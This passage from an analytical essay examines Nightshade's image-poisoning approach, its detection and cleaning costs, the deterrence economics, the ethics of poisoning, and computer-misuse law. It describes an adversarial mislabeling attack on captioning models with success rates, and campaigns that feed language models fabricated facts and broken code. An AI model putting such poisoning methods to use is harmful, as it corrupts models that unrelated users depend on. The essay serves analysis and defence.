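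The expense of cleaning images is a better argument for Nightshade than for tools like Mist and Glaze. Someone who wants to imitate an artist has to clean a dozen pictures, while the developer of a base model has hundreds of millions. Pleimling and colleagues used GPT-4o on only some of their images in certain case studies because of its price. Wu and colleagues needed more than 26 days to clean 50,000 images on one graphics card with DiffPure, an older diffusion-based method. At that speed, 600 million images would take about 850 years of processor time, compared with about seventeen for training Stable Diffusion 1.4. The processors differ, and newer methods may be faster, but no developer would clean everything this way. Detection is a more serious threat to Nightshade, because it would make more sense to run a detector that needs little computation first and then clean or discard only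 the images it flags.

### The developers' replies

Nightshade's developers acknowledged that it may not be future-proof, according to the summary of its limitations in Weights & Biases' *Nightshade A New Tool to Protect Artists Against AI Bad Actors*. The computer scientist Gautam Kamath made the same point to Scientific American about cloaking tools in general. An attack can be updated as defences improve, but the update does not change pictures already online, so a developer can store a shaded picture today and filter it next year with a method that did not exist when the artist posted it.

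The group's main technical response has been to look for other weak points in the training process. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 image generators and found that, since DALL-E 3 in 2023, every developer that has documented its captioning has used vision-language models to write captions. They then developed an attack on the captioner, which they call adversarial mislabeling. The attacker alters a photograph of a statue, for example, until its features in the captioning model match those of a cat. The captioner then describes a cat, so the developer's own software creates a dirty-label sample from a picture that looks harmless. Because the picture still shows a statue, this poison should work on any generator that trains on the caption.

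Between 71% and 93% of the altered pictures received the wrong caption, depending on the captioner and the dataset. Wu and colleagues then updated Stable Diffusion 2.1 on sets of 12,500 image-caption pairs that included 125 mislabelled pictures for each of 25 concepts. The models drew the wrong thing 88% to 98% of the time. But the mislabelled pictures made up a quarter of the training data, far more than artists could expect to contribute. A model trained from scratch is a better test, because the 500 poison samples per concept made up only about 2.5% of its data. The success rate was still 97%.

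Simple defences stopped the basic attack. Compressing pictures as JPEGs before captioning them prevented all the mislabelling, and a filter for poorly matched captions removed all the poison along with 5% of the clean data. After the perturbation was redesigned to withstand both defences, mislabelling under compression rose to 89% and the filter caught only 6% of the poison. Choosing at random among captions from three models, weighted towards better matches, reduced the attack's success rate only to 60%.

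The redesigned attack assumes that the attacker knows which defences the developer uses and has a copy of the captioning model. Many developers use public captioners, but OpenAI and Google use their own. The basic attack fooled unfamiliar captioners less than 1% of the time. A stronger version, optimised against eight image encoders at once, fooled a commercial captioner from Microsoft 42% of the time and one from Google 45%. After training on the successful samples, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed on 73% to 82% of prompts. When the researchers disclosed the weakness, Microsoft replied that there was no security impact.

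Wu and colleagues expect a cat-and-mouse game that raises the cost of training. That seems plausible, but the developer moves last. The attacker has to guess future defences before posting a picture, while the developer can examine the picture before responding. Adversarial mislabeling is also a research result, and the Nightshade program that artists have downloaded doesn't include it.

### Evidence from deployed models

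There is no documented case of Nightshade damaging a commercial model. The project's website, the Chicago group's later papers, research on defeating the tool and press coverage up to 2026 mention neither such a case nor an independent replication of the main experiment, in which a few hundred shaded images corrupt a concept. Foerster and colleagues worked with Nightshade's images independently, but their published results concern detecting and cleaning the images. The Chicago group carried out the successful attacks described so far, on models that its members trained or updated themselves. Its work with commercial captioners is the closest it has come to a deployed system, but the generator it poisoned there was its own copy of Stable Diffusion.

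The lack of reported damage is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Companies rarely disclose what they train on, and one that found a fault in a new model would have little reason to announce the cause. It could also test the model before release and, if prompts for dogs produced cats, go back to the previous version. The company would then lose the money it had spent on the update without its customers ever seeing the fault.

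## Whether poisoning deters unlicensed scraping, and whether it is justified

### The deterrence argument

According to *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), Nightshade's developers wrote that they want to make unlicensed pictures more expensive to train on, and that breaking models is not the purpose. They argue that opt-outs are weak because a company can ignore them without consequence. When some pictures are poisoned, a company that scrapes indiscriminately has to check its pictures or risk damaging its model. Checking hundreds of millions of pictures is expensive, and a model that has learned the wrong meaning for a word is hard to repair. If the cost of unlicensed training rises far enough, paying artists for a licence becomes the cheaper option.

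These two aims are hard to separate, because a company has no reason to pay for checks unless unchecked pictures could break its model. Communications of the ACM reports that Zhao wants to make training on unlicensed content too risky to attempt.

The premise that opt-outs can't be enforced is weaker in Europe than it was in 2023. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs. Regulators can enforce this requirement, but an artist still can't check whether a training set contains a particular picture.

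### What filtering, cleaning and licensing would cost

A rough calculation can help show whether licensing becomes the cheaper option. Suppose a company has scraped 600 million pictures and 1% of them are shaded, which is probably an overestimate. Assume also that a graphics processor costs $2 an hour, a detector takes a twentieth of a second per picture, and a licence costs $1 per picture. The only measured figure is the cleaning time of about 45 seconds per picture, which comes from an experiment by Wu and colleagues with an older method.

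| What the company does | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scans everything and discards the flagged pictures | 8,300 | $17,000 |
| Scans everything and cleans the flagged pictures | 83,000 | $170,000 |
| Cleans everything without scanning | 7.5 million | $15 million |
| Licenses only the 6 million shaded pictures | – | $6 million |
| Licenses all 600 million pictures | – | $600 million |

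Even if the first two costs were ten times higher, they would still be less than the price of licensing the shaded pictures alone. Licensing a flagged picture would be cheaper than cleaning it only if the licence cost less than about 2.5 cents. The developers say Nightshade puts a "small incremental price" on each scraped image, and on these assumptions scanning an image costs about 0.003 cents.

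Skipping the checks might not ruin a company either. Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 150,000 processor hours, which would cost $300,000 at $2 an hour, so a company could lose that run twenty times before its losses matched the price of licences for the shaded pictures. Larger models are far more expensive to train, and a failed run also wastes time, but these risks are mainly a reason to pay for the scan rather than licences.

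If no detector worked, the company would have to either clean every image, for $15 million, or train on images that might be poisoned. The argument for deterrence therefore depends on Nightshade images being hard to detect, but LightShed detected nearly all of them.

Other kinds of poison are harder to filter. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. They found fabricated facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filter for training data, compared with 95.0% of real code, apparently because the filter checks a file's format and not whether the code is correct. This gives some support to the developers' general claim that companies can't clean scraped data cheaply, but not in the case of Nightshade,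 which a purpose-built detector can find.

### The "do-not-train" fallback

Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, asked Shan, one of the developers, how companies might respond. Shan said they might filter out the poisoned pictures, and that "we also win in those cases" because the companies would no longer be training on the artists' work. On this view, a shaded picture still works as an opt-out if companies filter it out before training.

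*Data Leverage* (2020), a paper on how the public can use its data to bargain with technology companies, makes the same point more generally. If a company can detect and delete poisoned data, the poisoning amounts to a data strike, in which people withhold their data. Such a strike can be worthwhile for the artist. Shading even has an advantage over opt-outs stored in metadata, which platforms strip out, because the perturbation is part of the picture and should remain in most copies. But a small strike puts little pressure on companies, because a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures performs almost as well without a few million of them.

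Detecting poisoned images keeps them out of training only if companies discard the images they flag. A company that can clean an image for a few cents may prefer to keep it, especially if it is skilled professional work, which is what artists most want to withhold. Cleaning the image would at least make it harder for the company to claim later that it did not know the artist objected, though it is unclear whether that would help the artist in court.

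The fallback of exclusion also conflicts with the original plan of deterrence, because a do-not-train mark should be as easy to detect as possible, while a deterrent works best when nobody can detect it. The developers' advice not to announce that a picture is shaded serves the deterrent. If exclusion were the main purpose, a public, standard mark would work better and wouldn't need to harm a model, but it would again rely on the company's good faith.

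### Has any company changed its behaviour?

Much of the support for Nightshade's deterrent effect consists of predictions. Zhao told Scientific American that Nightshade could "theoretically" push companies to pay. The computer scientist Junfeng Yang suggested that companies might become more willing to pay royalties, in an MIT Technology Review article republished by AIPressRoom as *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*. The Week reported that the illustrator Eva Toorenent expected companies to "think twice". None of the three cited a licensing deal or a change in scraping that Nightshade had caused.

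Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked in October 2023 how they might react to Nightshade, according to the copy of the article posted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Their silence could reflect concern, indifference or legal advice, so it does not show whether poisoning deters them.

Even a company that switched to licensed pictures would have had reasons besides poisoning. By January 2024 Google, Adobe, Shutterstock and Getty Images were offering to cover customers' legal costs for some image generators, but only where they were sure they had the rights to the training data. Shan told Keegan that companies had become more careful because of lawsuits, for instance by blocking prompts with the names of recent artists. Shan also expected the scraping to continue, perhaps with a little more care, because models need data from after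 2023.

Access to the web has become more restricted, mostly through blocking. Zhang and colleagues cite research on C4, a large public collection of web text, which found that more than 28% of its most actively maintained important sources became fully restricted to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, over a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers. Blocking costs a website owner almost nothing and can protect even a single picture, whereas shading takes time and needs thousands of participants. But blocking fails against crawlers that disguise themselves.

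If licensing does spread, the payments may go to the platforms that host artists' work, and the artists may receive nothing. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, an article in the Texas Law Review, points out that platforms license their users' work to AI companies or train their own models on it.

### Self-defence or sabotage

Zhao compares Nightshade to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge. In the University of Chicago's *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy*, Zhao describes the aim as giving "a little bit of teeth to copyright". The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Artists Are Using Poisoned Pixel Cloaks to Protect Their Art From AI* also uses the language of self-defence. *Data Poisoning as Resistance* (Schoettner, 2026) cites the argument that people who poison data to protect their privacy are often responding to earlier misuse. Artists who use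 Nightshade alter only their own pictures, and a company that never takes those pictures is not harmed.

The hot-sauce comparison is flawed because spiking a lunch hurts only the thief, while a poisoned model fails for everyone who uses it, including people who had no part in the scraping. *Data Leverage* treats this as a general feature of poisoning, which involves deception and can hurt the company only by making its service worse for other users. Shan accepts that there may be collateral damage but thinks it is justified because artists have so little power against large companies. This seems defensible for image generators, since a customer who asks for a dog and gets a cat can see the mistake at once, and the harm is mostly annoyance.

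That defence doesn't apply to the wider campaigns of 2026. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to feed language models enough bad information to make them less useful. Users may not notice a false statement about medicine or a fault in code. The activists also want to break the models, which Nightshade's developers say is not their aim. The campaigns could still affect Nightshade indirectly, because more poison on the web gives companies more reason to build detectors.

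Claire Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University offer a broader justification in an April 2026 article for The Conversation. They place data poisoning in a tradition of sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls, and argue that it may be ethical civil disobedience if AI companies violate people's rights with the state's approval. They acknowledge that because people trust AI systems too much, poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist.

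Tanner and colleagues quote the philosopher John Rawls on civil disobedience, but Nightshade fits his account badly. For Rawls, people engaged in civil disobedience break the law openly to appeal to the majority's sense of justice. Nightshade works best in secret, and it may not be illegal. Self-defence is a better description, so the test is whether the harm is proportionate and falls on the right party.

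Poisoning may well harm the wrong party. A shaded picture can damage the model of a company that paid the hosting platform for a licence as well as one that ignored an opt-out. It can also harm a university group or volunteer project that trains on a public collection somebody else scraped. Large companies can afford the scan in the table above and can hire people to build the detector. Small developers of open models may have neither the money nor the staff, so the tool could do the most damage to those who earn the least from artists' work. Artists could reply that small developers can ask permission too, and that a small budget doesn't entitle anyone to other people's pictures.

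People with worse motives can use the same technique. Zhao admits the risk of malicious use, but says that attackers would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to the largest models. The same limit applies to artists. The Nightshade paper suggests commercial uses, such as making a generator draw Teslas for anyone who asks for a luxury car. In *Data poisoning anti-AI theft tools emerge*, Braden Hancock of the data company Snorkel AI warns of unethical uses. But the article also includes the argument that if artists mask their own work and a company takes it anyway, "then it's your problem", meaning the company's.

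*Pick Your Poison*, in Brown Political Review, argues that Glaze and Nightshade may give artists a false sense of security, leading them to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The artists Autumn Beverly and Kelly McKernan have already cited the tools as a reason for putting their work back online. The worry seems right for Nightshade, since a single shaded picture does so little to protect its artist. Yacura (2024) is more favourable, writing in *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* that the tools "may provide some peace of mind" until stricter rules arrive. Jingna Zhang, the photographer who founded the art platform Cara, sees them as a first collective step. Her view is a reasonable argument for organising artists, but it should carry little weight with an artist deciding whether to upload a portfolio.

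Principled opposition to poisoning is rarer than the heated debate might suggest. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found that Nightshade was the most frequently mentioned anti-AI tool. In the communities that support AI, they found 14 posts criticising image cloaking, poisoning or traps for crawlers. Six of these doubted that the tools work, two said artists were free to use them, and none objected to using them in principle. This is a very small sample, and people who doubt that the tools work have little reason to condemn them.

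### Computer-misuse law

The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has two provisions that might apply. One forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. This gives an AI company little basis for a claim against the artist, because the company's crawler collects the images from the artist's page and the artist never accesses the company's computers.

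The Supreme Court also narrowed this provision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes from this that misusing a site one may lawfully access is not a violation. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that the law still covers some prompt injection, in which a user words a request to get around a model's restrictions. But this argument relies on the user bypassing a barrier in the code, which an artist does not do by posting a picture.

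The second provision, section 1030(a)(5)(A), is the greater risk. It applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a system. Prosecutors can bring charges, and victims can sue. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues concluded in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) that a poisoning attack probably violates this provision.

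However, they had in mind an attacker who is a customer and feeds bad data directly into a service that learns from its users, as people did in 2016 with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. An artist who posts a shaded picture on a personal website sends nothing to the company, which chooses to copy it. A prosecutor could reply that posting a picture for crawlers to find still "causes" its transmission. It would be harder to prove that one artist's pictures damaged a model, since a few shaded images have no measurable effect. Intent would matter too, and an artist who hopes companies will stay away is in a better position than one who has publicly called for wrecking their models. An organised campaign could supply both the scale and the evidence of intent that a single user lacks.

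In an earlier paper, *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues were more hesitant. They thought that poisoning a medical dataset "could plausibly" violate the Act, but found the question less clear for open-ended systems, where it is hard to say when a harmless input becomes malicious or when the system counts as damaged. Image generators are open-ended in this sense, and they already draw some things badly without poison.

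An individual who shades their own work and posts it on their own site seems unlikely to break the American statute, though a court could read its wording differently. British law may be stricter about intent, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, if they know their act is unauthorised. Tanner and colleagues say that interfering with a model would probably also breach an AI company's terms of service. Those terms don't bind someone who has never used the service, but they could bind an artist who posts shaded pictures on a platform whose owner trains models on users' uploads.

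The EU's AI Act addresses poisoning by placing duties on developers. Article 15(5), which Schoettner quotes, requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that include data poisoning. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an ordinary image generator would normally fall outside it. The article neither makes data poisoning an offence nor exempts people who poison data to protect their own work. It does make detection a legal duty for the systems it covers, and Nightshade is less of a threat to a company that already has a detector.
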